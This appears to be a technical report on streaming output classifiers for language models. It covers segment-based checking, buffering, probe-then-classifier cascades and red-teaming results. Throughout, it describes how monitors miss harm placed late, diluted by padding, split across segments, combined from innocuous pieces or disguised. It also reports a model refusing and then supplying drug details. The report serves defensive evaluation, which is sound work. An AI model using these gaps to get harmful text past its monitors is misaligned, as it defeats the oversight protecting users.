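An operator who cannot retrain a classifier can still decide how much text it processes at once, when users receive that text, and which responses get a second, more expensive check. These decisions can make up for some of the classifier's weaknesses in detecting harm that appears late or is spread thinly through a response.

### Giving the classifier less text at a time

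Most classifiers miss a short harmful passage in a long text because the harmless text around it outweighs it. Chen and colleagues cut long texts into segments of 64, 128, 256 or 512 words, ran the classifier on each one, and called the whole text harmful if the classifier flagged any segment. A 60-word passage makes up 1.5% of a 4,096-word text, but 23% of a 256-word segment that contains all of it.

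They tested this on two existing sets of model responses, which they padded with Wikipedia text to between about 1,000 and 16,000 words. The average F1 of six classifiers rose from 51.8 to 78.5 on one set and from 53.6 to 76.0 on the other. The effect varied widely between classifiers. On the first set, NemotronGuardV3's F1 rose from 13.9 to 84.4, Qwen3Guard-Gen's did not change, and PolyGuard's fell by half a point.

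Some of the largest gains probably came from fixing the unreadable outputs that certain classifiers produce on long texts. LlamaGuard3 is a cleaner test because it produced no unreadable outputs, even on the longest texts in the main benchmark. It still gained 18 and 22 points, so checking in segments does seem to reduce dilution itself.

These scores come from a two-step policy. The classifier first reads the whole text, and if it flags the text, that verdict stands. Otherwise, the software uses the text's length and whether it is a prompt or a response to look up the settings that worked best for that classifier in a table. Including the first reading, the classifier processes 1.4 times the original number of tokens for 256-word texts and 2.9 times for 32,768-word texts.

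Across five test sets, using one fixed setting for each classifier raised the average score from 61.8 to 82.2, and the full policy, which adds the table, raised it only slightly further, to 83.6. This is useful for streaming, because a response's length and full text aren't available until it ends. A live service can check fixed segments as the model completes them, so late passages get the same check as early ones.

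Chen and colleagues' other remedy sharpens the classifier's attention without splitting the text. In the attention heads that most consistently give extra weight to harmful passages, it divides the relevance scores by a number below one before softmax turns them into weights. In the earlier example, a token with a score gap of 6 got 1.2% of the attention in a text of 32,768 tokens. Dividing by 0.5 doubles the gap to 12 and raises that share to 83%. The operator needs access to the classifier's internals but doesn't have to know where the harmful passage is.

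Sharpening raised average F1 on the two sets to 71.4 and 68.8, less than checking in segments did. But it used fewer tokens on long texts, at most 1.8 times the original number.

### What the extra checks cost in false alarms

False alarms add up over segments as they do over tokens. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless segments and its errors are independent, the chance that it stops a harmless response of 64 segments is 1 − 0.999⁶⁴, or 6.2%. To keep the false-alarm rate at 0.1% for the whole response, the rate per segment would have to be about 0.0016%.

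The operator has to raise the threshold to achieve this, which lowers recall. If the scores of innocent segments follow a bell curve, the threshold must move from 3.1 to about 4.2 standard deviations above their average. If the scores of harmful segments have the same spread and average 5 standard deviations above the innocent average, the operator would then catch 80% of harmful segments instead of 97%.

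Correlated errors make the true rate lower than 6.2%. If the segments fell into groups of four that the classifier always judged alike, the response would have only 16 independent chances of a false alarm, and the rate would be 1.6%. If the classifier always judged all 64 segments alike, the rate would stay at 0.1%. Dividing the allowed rate by the number of checks always keeps the overall rate within the limit, because the chance of at least one false alarm cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances, but it may be much stricter than necessary.

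Chen and colleagues measured how false alarms grow in practice. The table shows the average share of safe texts that the six classifiers wrongly flagged. The "if independent" column extrapolates from the rate for four segments.

| Length of text | 64-word segments | Wrongly flagged | If independent | 512-word segments | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 words | 4 | 21.8% | 21.8% | 1 | 14.2% |
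| 1,024 | 16 | 30.8% | 62.6% | 2 | 16.6% |
| 4,096 | 64 | 44.3% | 98.0% | 8 | 22.2% |
| 16,384 | 256 | 64.2% | Nearly 100% | 32 | 29.7% |
| 32,768 | 512 | 75.5% | Nearly 100% | 64 | 34.9% |

The growth is far slower than it would be if false alarms in different segments were independent, but this comparison exaggerates the difference. The safe samples in these texts came from safety benchmarks and were more likely to cause false alarms than the Wikipedia filler, which supplied nearly all the added segments. Averaging six classifiers also exaggerates the difference, because a classifier that already flags almost everything has little room to get worse.

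Even so, on the first response set the full policy wrongly flagged 31.5% of safe texts with segments and 26.3% without, and no commercial service could accept rates this high. The F1 scores understate the problem because a third to a half of the texts in the two sets were harmful, whereas harmful responses are rare in ordinary traffic. Chen and colleagues did not raise the threshold to compensate for the extra false positives, so their results don't show how much recall segments would add at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

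Longer segments cause fewer false alarms but bring back some of the dilution. A 15-word passage fills 23% of a 64-word segment and 3% of a 512-word one.

### What a cut can hide

A cut between segments can split a harmful passage. If a 60-word passage starts at a random point, the chance of a split is 59/64, or 92%, with 64-word segments, and 23% with 256-word segments. One of the two parts still has at least 30 words, which may be enough to detect plainly harmful wording, but may not be if one part names a substance and the other says what to do with it.

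If segments overlap, a short passage will appear whole in at least one of them. With a 256-word segment starting every 128 words, this holds for any passage of up to 129 words. The overlap doubles the number of checks, but neighboring segments share half their text, so their false alarms tend to occur together.

Overlapping the segments does not solve the problem of passages that are harmful only together. In the pottery guide, the first of four such passages begins at word 801 and the last ends at word 1,915, and each falls in a different 256-word segment. A segment would need at least 1,115 words to contain all four, and they would then make up about 5% of it. Chen and colleagues' policy has the advantage of starting with a reading of the whole text, the only step in which a classifier could recognise the combination.

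*Withholding the Completing Chunk* (Frost, 2026) describes a narrow case where a monitor can connect distant pieces without rereading everything. The monitor looks for pairs of text patterns and blocks the response once both have appeared, however far apart they are. It records which patterns it has found and how far it has matched the others. A fixed overlap between segments would not be enough, because a single pattern can span more text than the overlap holds. In 101,653 tests, the monitor made the same decision at every release point as a program that searched all the text again each time.

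This amounts to detecting joint harm with j = 2 and an unlimited memory horizon, but only for exact wording. The list of patterns determines in advance what the monitor stores. The monitor misses paraphrases, and nobody can list every way of expressing a dangerous step.

Zhang and Wan propose RST-Guarder, a method for combining segment scores that is meant to recover some of the meaning lost when a text is cut into segments. RST stands for rhetorical structure theory, which describes a text as a tree of related parts. A parser builds this tree, and the method combines the scores step by step along the tree, without further training.

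This may be why it reduces false positives. For example, a segment that quotes a threat could count for less if an explanation followed in the next one that the quotation came from a play. During streaming, however, that explanation may not exist yet, and each new sentence can change the tree. The method therefore seems better suited to finished responses or text the service is still holding back.

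### Releasing text only after checking it

If a service checks a response in 256-word segments (about 340 tokens) and releases text immediately, the user can read a whole harmful passage before the segment is complete. The service can avoid this by holding the newest text in a buffer.

Let d be the number of tokens the model writes between the onset and the moment the monitor stops the response, including those written while the classifier is running. If the service always holds back the newest B tokens, then

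exposure = max(0, d − B)

and, at a writing speed of v tokens per second, users receive each token B/v seconds later than they otherwise would. The delay does not add up. The response starts late and then streams at its normal speed.

The table assumes a speed of 50 tokens per second and a monitor that stops a response 40 tokens after the onset.

| Tokens held back | Delay | Harmful tokens the user receives |
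|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 40 |
| 10 | 0.2 seconds | 30 |
| 40 | 0.8 seconds | 0 |
| All 2,000 (full detection) | 40 seconds | 0 |

The formula doesn't include the onset, so late harm needs no larger buffer than early harm unless the monitor reacts to it more slowly. A buffer doesn't help if the monitor never reacts. If a monitor needs 40 tokens to react and a harmful passage begins 30 tokens before the end, the response will be complete before the monitor reacts. The service should therefore run a separate, more thorough check before releasing the last of the buffer.

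*SentGuard* describes a system that holds back one chunk at a time. While the model writes the next chunk, a classifier with four billion parameters judges the prompt and the response up to the end of the held chunk. The system releases the chunk only if that text passes. *SentGuard* calls these chunks sentences, but the system also splits at commas, so they average only about ten tokens.

Running the classifier while the model keeps writing avoids most of the delay. Each check takes 36 milliseconds on average, so pausing the model for each of 16 checks would add 576 milliseconds to a 160-token response. At 160 tokens per second, the model takes 62.5 milliseconds to write a 10-token chunk, so each check finishes before the next chunk does, and only the final check adds delay. At 320 tokens per second, the model writes chunks slightly faster than the classifier checks them, and the response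 ends about 0.1 seconds late. Users also wait at the start for the first chunk, which takes half a second to write at 20 tokens per second.

Users can still receive harmful text even when every chunk is checked. If the classifier recognises a harmful passage only at its third chunk, the user has already received the first two, or about 20 tokens. Holding back two more chunks would prevent this.

SentGuard caught 90.5% of harmful responses within their first two chunks, averaged over five test sets. The researchers added prefixes of each harmful response to the training data, labelling those that ended before the first harmful sentence as safe and those that ended shortly after it began as unsafe. On the WildGuard test set, this raised the share caught within two chunks from 61% to 89%.

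But a high detection rate in the first twenty or so tokens is possible only if most responses are harmful almost immediately, or if the classifier predicts harm from the opening. In either case, the rate doesn't show how well the classifier would recognise a harmful passage that begins 2,000 tokens in. Each check covers the whole response so far, so the classifier can connect distant passages, but a large amount of harmless text can also mask a short harmful passage. The researchers trained it on inputs of at most 2,048 tokens.

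It wrongly stopped an average of 7.4% of safe responses, counting any response flagged at any point. If that rate applies to responses of 16 chunks and errors are independent, about 62% of safe 2,000-token responses would be stopped. Chen and colleagues' measurements suggest that the rate would grow more slowly than this, but even 7.4% is too high for most services.

### Using the reader's time

People read perhaps four words a second, much more slowly than a fast model writes. A service could therefore show text at, say, 10 tokens per second while the model writes at 50. The buffer of unshown text would grow by 40 tokens every second. When the model had written an innocent opening of 1,000 tokens, the user would have received 200 and the service would still hold 800.

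Late harm would then be easier to contain than early harm. After 13 seconds, the buffer would be large enough to cover the 520-token delay in the stricter CUSUM example. It would also help with joint harm. When the model finished the fourth passage of the pottery guide, after about 51 seconds, the user would have received fewer than 400 words. The first passage begins at word 801, so the service could withhold all four. With a small buffer, it could withhold only the last, and the user would already have the other three.

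People who want the whole response quickly, for instance to copy a document or run some code, would wait nearly four and a half minutes for 2,000 words instead of 53 seconds.

### What withdrawal can undo

Some services release text immediately and remove it later if a check fails. In November 2023, Microsoft warned that harmful text could arrive before the warning from its asynchronous filter, and it offered the feature only to approved customers. AWS's guardrails hold text back by default.

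Removing text from the screen can protect a reader who hasn't reached it yet. If harmful text begins at word 1,600 and the service removes it a second later, a person reading at four words a second is still fewer than 200 words into the response. Removal can also keep the passage out of the conversation's history, so the model doesn't build on it in its next reply.

Withdrawing text after it has been sent cannot make anyone forget what they have read, or delete a copy. It does almost nothing against an adversary, who can save every token on arrival with a simple program. Exposure should therefore be measured by the number of tokens sent, not the number still on the screen when the monitor reacts.

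### Paying for a better classifier only when needed

A large classifier can judge difficult text better than a small one, but running it on every response is expensive. Cunningham and colleagues built an exchange classifier that judges the response in batches of tokens as the model writes it. It was larger than the old output classifier, and the new system cost about 50% more to run than the previous one.

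They reduced the computation needed by using a cascade, in which a small first stage checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a better second stage. A false alarm in the first stage uses some extra computation but does not stop the response, so the first stage can use a much lower threshold than a monitor that acts alone.

In the first version, both stages were language models. The first stage used about a third as much compute per exchange as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. If a second-stage check uses 1 unit of compute, the average exchange used about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units, 77% of it in the first stage. The final version replaced the first stage with the activation probe described earlier, which uses almost no compute. The probe escalated 5.5% of traffic, so the average fell to 0.055 units, about an eighth of the first version's.

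| System | Relative computing cost | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier alone | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final system used about a fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier alone. Part of this saving came from the cascade, and part came from newer models and more efficient software, which cut the second-stage classifier's own compute to about a third.

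Cunningham and colleagues measured the final system on a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that only about one in 110 escalations ended in a refusal.

For an escalated exchange, the final score is 0.55 times the probe's raw score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. On a collection of past attacks, combining them worked better than either alone because the two made different mistakes. The researchers chose the weights using the same attacks they tested on, but equal weights did nearly as well, so this probably had little effect on the result.

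A classifier that reads the prompt as well as the response has more text to judge, which is a drawback when the harm is sparse. If a 2,000-word response contains 60 harmful words, adding a 3,000-word prompt lowers the harmful share from 3% to 1.2%.

### When the first stage stays silent

The second stage reads an exchange only if the probe's score passes the escalation threshold, so the first stage limits the whole system's recall. If the first stage escalates 99% of ordinary attacks and the second stage catches 97% of those, the system catches about 96%. If the first stage escalates only 40% of responses with brief late passages, the system cannot catch more than 40% of them.

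A late, dense passage should still trigger escalation, because the innocent opening loses nearly all its weight in the probe's moving average within a few dozen tokens. The low threshold also helps detect sparse harm. In the toy example, 50 scattered pairs of harmful tokens each raised the moving average from −2 to about −0.7, too low to stop the response at a threshold of zero. An escalation threshold of −1 would send the response to the second stage at the first pair. But a single innocent token with a score of 6.5 would also trigger escalation.

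Harm that arises only when passages are combined may never trigger escalation, because each passage can look as innocent as the text around it. A first stage that looks for subjects instead of attacks might do better. Cunningham and colleagues describe how OpenAI uses a fast classifier to check whether content is related to biology before a second classifier, which uses more compute, evaluates it. Such a filter could flag all four passages of a biology answer even if each looks innocent. But it would also flag every biology lesson, and it would miss harm in subjects it doesn't cover.

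Escalation doesn't guarantee the right verdict either. Suppose the probe scores a short harmful passage at +4, but the second-stage classifier scores the whole exchange, including thousands of harmless words, at −6. The combined score is 2.2 − 2.7 = −0.5, which is below a threshold of zero, so the response continues. Giving the second stage the segment that triggered the probe, as well as the whole exchange, might prevent this.

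A service could also escalate some responses regardless of the probe's score. If 3% of responses are longer than 2,000 tokens, sending all of them to the second stage would raise the escalation rate from 5.5% to at most 8.5%. The second stage's computation would rise by a larger proportion because these responses are long.

Random checks on finished responses would show how much the first stage misses. If one response in 100,000 contains late harm that the probe misses, then on a service with ten million responses a day, running full detection on a random 1% would cover about one such response a day. The check would come too late to keep the user from seeing the passage, and the classifier might miss it too, but over several months these checks could reveal a weakness that would never show up in the probe's own alarms.

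## What red-teaming has tested and what it has not

In red-teaming, people attack a working system and change their approach when it blocks them, which a fixed collection of test texts cannot do. Cunningham and colleagues ran four red-teaming campaigns, one against each version of the classifiers that led to Anthropic's 2026 design.

### What counted as a break

Testers had live access to the protected model and received eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They had to find one strategy that would get detailed answers to as many of the questions as possible. The top bounty was between $25,000 and $35,000, depending on the campaign.

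To grade the answers, the researchers first had a model without safeguards answer each question. They turned its answers into a rubric of key points and used language models to count how many of those points each submitted response covered. A response counted as harmful if it covered at least half as many points as the unprotected model's answer. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it produced harmful responses to at least six of the eight questions.

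The campaigns used the grading method of Sharma and colleagues, who instructed the grader to examine the entire response. Harmful detail scattered through a long answer should therefore score as high as the same detail in one paragraph. But the grader is also a language model, and it may miss a few harmful sentences in a long text, as many safety classifiers do.

The high bar also excludes smaller leaks. An attack that fully answered five questions would not count, nor would one that got 45% of the detail on all eight. A response with a single 15-word harmful passage would rarely cover half a rubric.

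### Results for four systems

| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries | Attacks that answered all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier alone | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 1 |
| Cascade of two language models | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0 |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0 |

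Testers estimated that they spent an average of 27 hours developing each of the four attacks that got the oldest system to answer every question. The only such attack on the exchange classifier took 100 hours. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system, and the only high-risk vulnerability they found took 30 hours to find.

The bounty program found no attack on the cascade that worked across the questions. Expert testers outside the program did, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

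These counts are too small to rank the newer systems. If the final system and the cascade were equally robust, the final system would do at least this well by chance about half the time. The 95% confidence interval for the final system's rate is about 0.1 to 28 vulnerabilities per million queries, which includes the rate for the oldest system. There is stronger evidence that exchange classifiers as a group are better than the older design. The three systems that use them had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, and a result this good would occur only about 4.5% of the time if they were no better.

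Those calculations generously treat queries as independent, even though a tester may send thousands while developing one attack. The campaigns also differed in the model being protected, and for the last two systems, Cunningham and colleagues replaced four of the eight questions, gave testers practice questions with rubrics, and changed the rewards.

The abstracts of the preprint and of the version in the proceedings of ICLR, a machine learning conference, both report a 40-fold reduction in computation, a refusal rate of 0.05% and more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming. Summaries that give a 5.4-fold reduction and a refusal rate of 0.036% describe an earlier system, the cascade of two language models.

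### What the testers found

Red-teaming of the oldest system exposed two kinds of weakness: harmful requests scattered through innocent material, and harmful answers in disguised wording. Neither finding isolates the effect of harmful content starting late in a response.

Late placement may still work. Cunningham and colleagues do not break down the successful attacks by where in the answer the harm began, so some may have involved long answers. The bounty also rewarded any strategy that worked across many questions, so a tester who had found a good disguise had little reason to also hide the harm late in the answer.

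The disguises made the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues tested two of them on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four possible answers each. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly without a disguise, 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. Guessing would give 25%, so the first disguise removed about 85% of the model's advantage over guessing and the second about half.

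They did not measure how much accuracy a model loses when it adds innocent padding. The loss is probably much smaller, because the model could write the harmful passage in plain words. It might still lose some accuracy if it had to keep a long answer coherent at the same time. A simple test would be to have a model answer the same science questions after 1,600 words of related explanation.

If padding leaves accuracy intact, a padded attack would be more dangerous than a disguised one that gets past the monitor equally often. Anthropic's draft scale for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks gives a lower score for capability gain when only some of the outputs work and the attacker needs expertise to pick them out.

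### What the measurements can hide

When Cunningham and colleagues tested their probes on recorded attacks, they counted a flag at any point as a successful defence. Suppose a response contains 400 words of dangerous instructions and the classifier flags it at the 390th word. This would count as a success, although the adversary would already have nearly all the instructions. Under the rubric, half the detail is enough to count as harmful, so the defence may have failed about 200 words earlier.

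Grading only the text sent before the stop would fix this. The problem is probably smaller in the live campaigns, because a tester whose response was cut off could still have submitted the part that arrived, but the paper doesn't specify whether partial responses earned credit.

The recorded attacks were also limited to 20,000 tokens of context, or roughly 15,000 words. That left plenty of room for a 2,000-word response that turned harmful near the end. The limit matters more for long prompts, since a 17,000-token prompt would leave only 3,000 tokens for the response. A more serious gap is that the results aren't broken down by response length or by where the harm begins. If the probe missed 1% of attacks with early harm and 20% of those with late harm, but only 2% of attacks had late harm, it would still miss only about 1.4% overall, the same as the best probe's measured rate.

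The *TRACE* results showed that false alarms can also be concentrated in long responses. Suppose 3% of innocent responses are very long, and the monitor stops 1% of those and 0.02% of the rest. The overall false alarm rate is only about 0.05%, but someone who asks for a very long answer is fifty times as likely to have it cut off as someone who asks for a shorter one.

### What current laboratory reports add

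OpenAI and Anthropic now describe their output monitors in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Google DeepMind's study of probes for Gemini, described earlier, tested them only on prompts.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes classifiers that read the model's activations during higher-risk uses. When the activations suggest that harmful content may be coming, the system pauses the stream and runs a separate check, then either blocks the response or lets it continue. A false alarm from the activation classifiers therefore causes only a short delay, so they can use a low threshold, like the first stage of Anthropic's cascade.

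OpenAI tested the model and its safeguards together, using known attacks, variations on them and automated searches for new ones. One part of the testing took an estimated 200,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. The searches found new jailbreaks that made the model help develop software exploits, and OpenAI added defences against them. Four outside companies then looked for jailbreaks that would unlock forbidden behaviour and still leave the model capable enough to be useful. They found none that met OpenAI's criteria.

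SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks, found that the protected model refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the share of harmless requests it allowed fell from 99% to 95.3%. Some of the improvement may therefore come from refusing more requests of every kind, and measuring how much would require a comparison at the same false positive rate. The card's safeguards section does not break down any results by response length or by where in the response the harmful content begins.

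Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a similar two-stage design for cybersecurity. An automated attacker could make up to 400 calls to the protected model, learn when it was blocked, and go back to an earlier point to try something else. Fable 5.1 resisted this attacker about as well as the previous version did. In a separate test by the security company Gray Swan, an automated attacker got useful information for two of 200 questions.

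Another outside group, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours on the system without finding a universal jailbreak. It reported 11 possible breaks, ten of which consisted of requests that Anthropic's policy allows individually. In four of those, the testers eventually obtained a working exploit with help from a weaker model. The harm in these four cases came from combining pieces, but the pieces were spread over separate requests and two models. The results show that testers try combining harmless pieces, but not whether a monitor would recognise such a combination within one response.

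The system card also contains some evidence of harmful content that a model itself wrote late in a response. On single harmful requests, without the extra safeguards used in production, Fable 5.1 gave harmless responses 94.7% of the time, compared with 96.3% for Claude Opus 5. Most of the difference came from questions about illegal drugs, where Fable tended to refuse the explicit request and then give related practical details. Anthropic notes that its grading was deliberately strict and that many of these responses discouraged drug use. The rate of harmless responses rose to 99.5% with the instructions used on Anthropic's consumer website.

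These openings were presumably short, so the result is weak evidence about harm that begins 1,600 words in. But it shows that harmful detail can follow an opening refusal in ordinary use. A classifier that relied mainly on the beginning of a reply, as Chen and colleagues suspect many do, could easily misjudge such a response.

Government testers have mostly exposed weaknesses unrelated to where harmful content appears in a response. Anthropic reports that teams from the UK and US found ways around its early classifiers, including a universal jailbreak that encoded the harmful exchange. Like the disguises in the bounty program, this jailbreak changed how the harmful content was worded. Its discovery led to a redesign rather than a simple patch.

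Robustness results also depend on how many harmless requests a company is willing to block. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic chose a wide "safety margin" in cybersecurity, which blocks many harmless requests to reduce the chance of missing a dangerous one. It made a similar choice in biology and expected many false positives. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* says that the newer model's safeguards automatically route many flagged questions in these fields to less capable models, so a user whose harmless question is flagged can get a lower-quality answer instead of none. A classifier that catches nearly everything with a wide margin might catch much less at a false positive rate of 0.05%.

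### A test that would answer the question

Testers can separate the effects of onset, harmful share and spread by varying each one while holding response length fixed. In a 2,000-word response, the harmful text could reasonably start at word 1, 501, 1,001, 1,601 or 1,901. Not every combination is possible, because a late onset leaves little room for harmful text and a passage of a few words is rarely harmful by itself. The table shows the combinations that remain if each passage has at least 15 words.

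| Harmful share | Harmful words | Number of passages | Latest onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | 1 | Word 1,901 |
| 3% | 60 | 1 or 4 | Word 1,901 |
| 10% | 200 | 1, 4 or 12 | Word 1,601 |
| 20% | 400 | 1, 4 or 12 | Word 1,601 for one passage, word 1,001 for more |

This gives 37 cells. With 200 responses in each, a fall in recall from 90% to 80% between two cells would be statistically significant about four times out of five. The whole grid would need 7,400 harmful responses. Using the same harmful passages in several cells would make the comparisons more precise, since some passages are easier to detect than others.

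Tests need separate conditions for harm that arises from several pieces combined, with the distance between the pieces varied from about 100 words to more than 1,000. If recall dropped sharply beyond a certain distance, that distance would directly measure how far apart the pieces can be before the monitor often fails to connect them.

Each harmful response should have a harmless counterpart with the same prompt, opening and length, in which harmless text on the same subject replaces the harmful passages. If the passages are harmful only in combination, replacing one is enough. Comparing the monitor's results on the two versions shows whether it is detecting harm or only a sensitive topic.

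They also help researchers interpret stops that come before the onset of harm. The two texts are identical up to that point, so a monitor that stops one should stop the other at the same word. Researchers should therefore report these early stops separately. If a monitor stops 30 of 200 harmful responses before the onset and 136 of the other 170 after it, its overall recall is 83%, but its recall on harm that has appeared is 80%.

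The threshold should be the same in every cell, because in real use nobody knows in advance where harm will begin. Researchers could set it so that the monitor stops 0.05% of ordinary innocent responses of the same length, counting a stop at any point in the response. Checking such a low rate takes a lot of text. If a monitor stopped none of 6,000 innocent responses, researchers could be 95% confident that its rate was below 0.05%. At a rate of 0.05%, a sample of 100,000 would contain about 50 false stops, enough to estimate the rate to within about 30%. The false positive rate on the twins would probably be higher, because they cover sensitive subjects.

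Each cell should report recall and the distribution of exposure, because a single average can hide a serious failure. Suppose a monitor stops 90% of responses after ten harmful words and misses the rest, each of which contains 60. Average exposure is only 15 words, even though one adversary in ten receives everything. The exposure for a missed response should include all of its harmful words. Running the rubric grader on only the text that was sent would also show how often an adversary got enough to be useful.

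**Natural long responses.** Inserted passages make a clean experiment possible, but a monitor could learn to detect the join. A second set should contain long responses that a model wrote in full, with people marking the onset and the harmful passages. These would not fill the grid evenly. Researchers could estimate the separate effects with a logistic regression such as

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b ln o + c ln s + d ln k + e ln N

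where p is the probability that the monitor catches the response, o is the onset, s the harmful share, k the number of passages and N the length. For a position-robust monitor, b and c would both be close to zero. If c were 0.7, halving the harmful share would multiply the odds of detection by about 0.62, which would lower recall from 90% to about 85%. If the natural and inserted responses gave very different estimates, the natural ones would be the better guide to live use.

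A grid covers only the placements its designers chose. To find out whether placement helps a determined adversary, researchers could let testers adapt their attempts and randomly split them into two groups with the same questions and time limit. The system would give one group answers of up to 300 words and the other answers of up to several thousand. If long answers make it easier to get harmful text past the monitor, the second group should succeed more often.

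Counting only high-risk vulnerabilities would make this experiment far too large. At the final system's rate of about five per million queries, reliably detecting a doubling would take about 4.6 million queries in each group, more than twenty times the number in the whole campaign against that system. Scoring the text each tester received against a rubric would give a result for every attempt, so a much smaller experiment could detect a difference.

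The researchers should also record which stage of the monitor blocked each attempt, as OpenAI did for its outside testers. If the group with long answers did better, these records would help show whether the first stage failed to escalate the responses or the second stage classified them as harmless.
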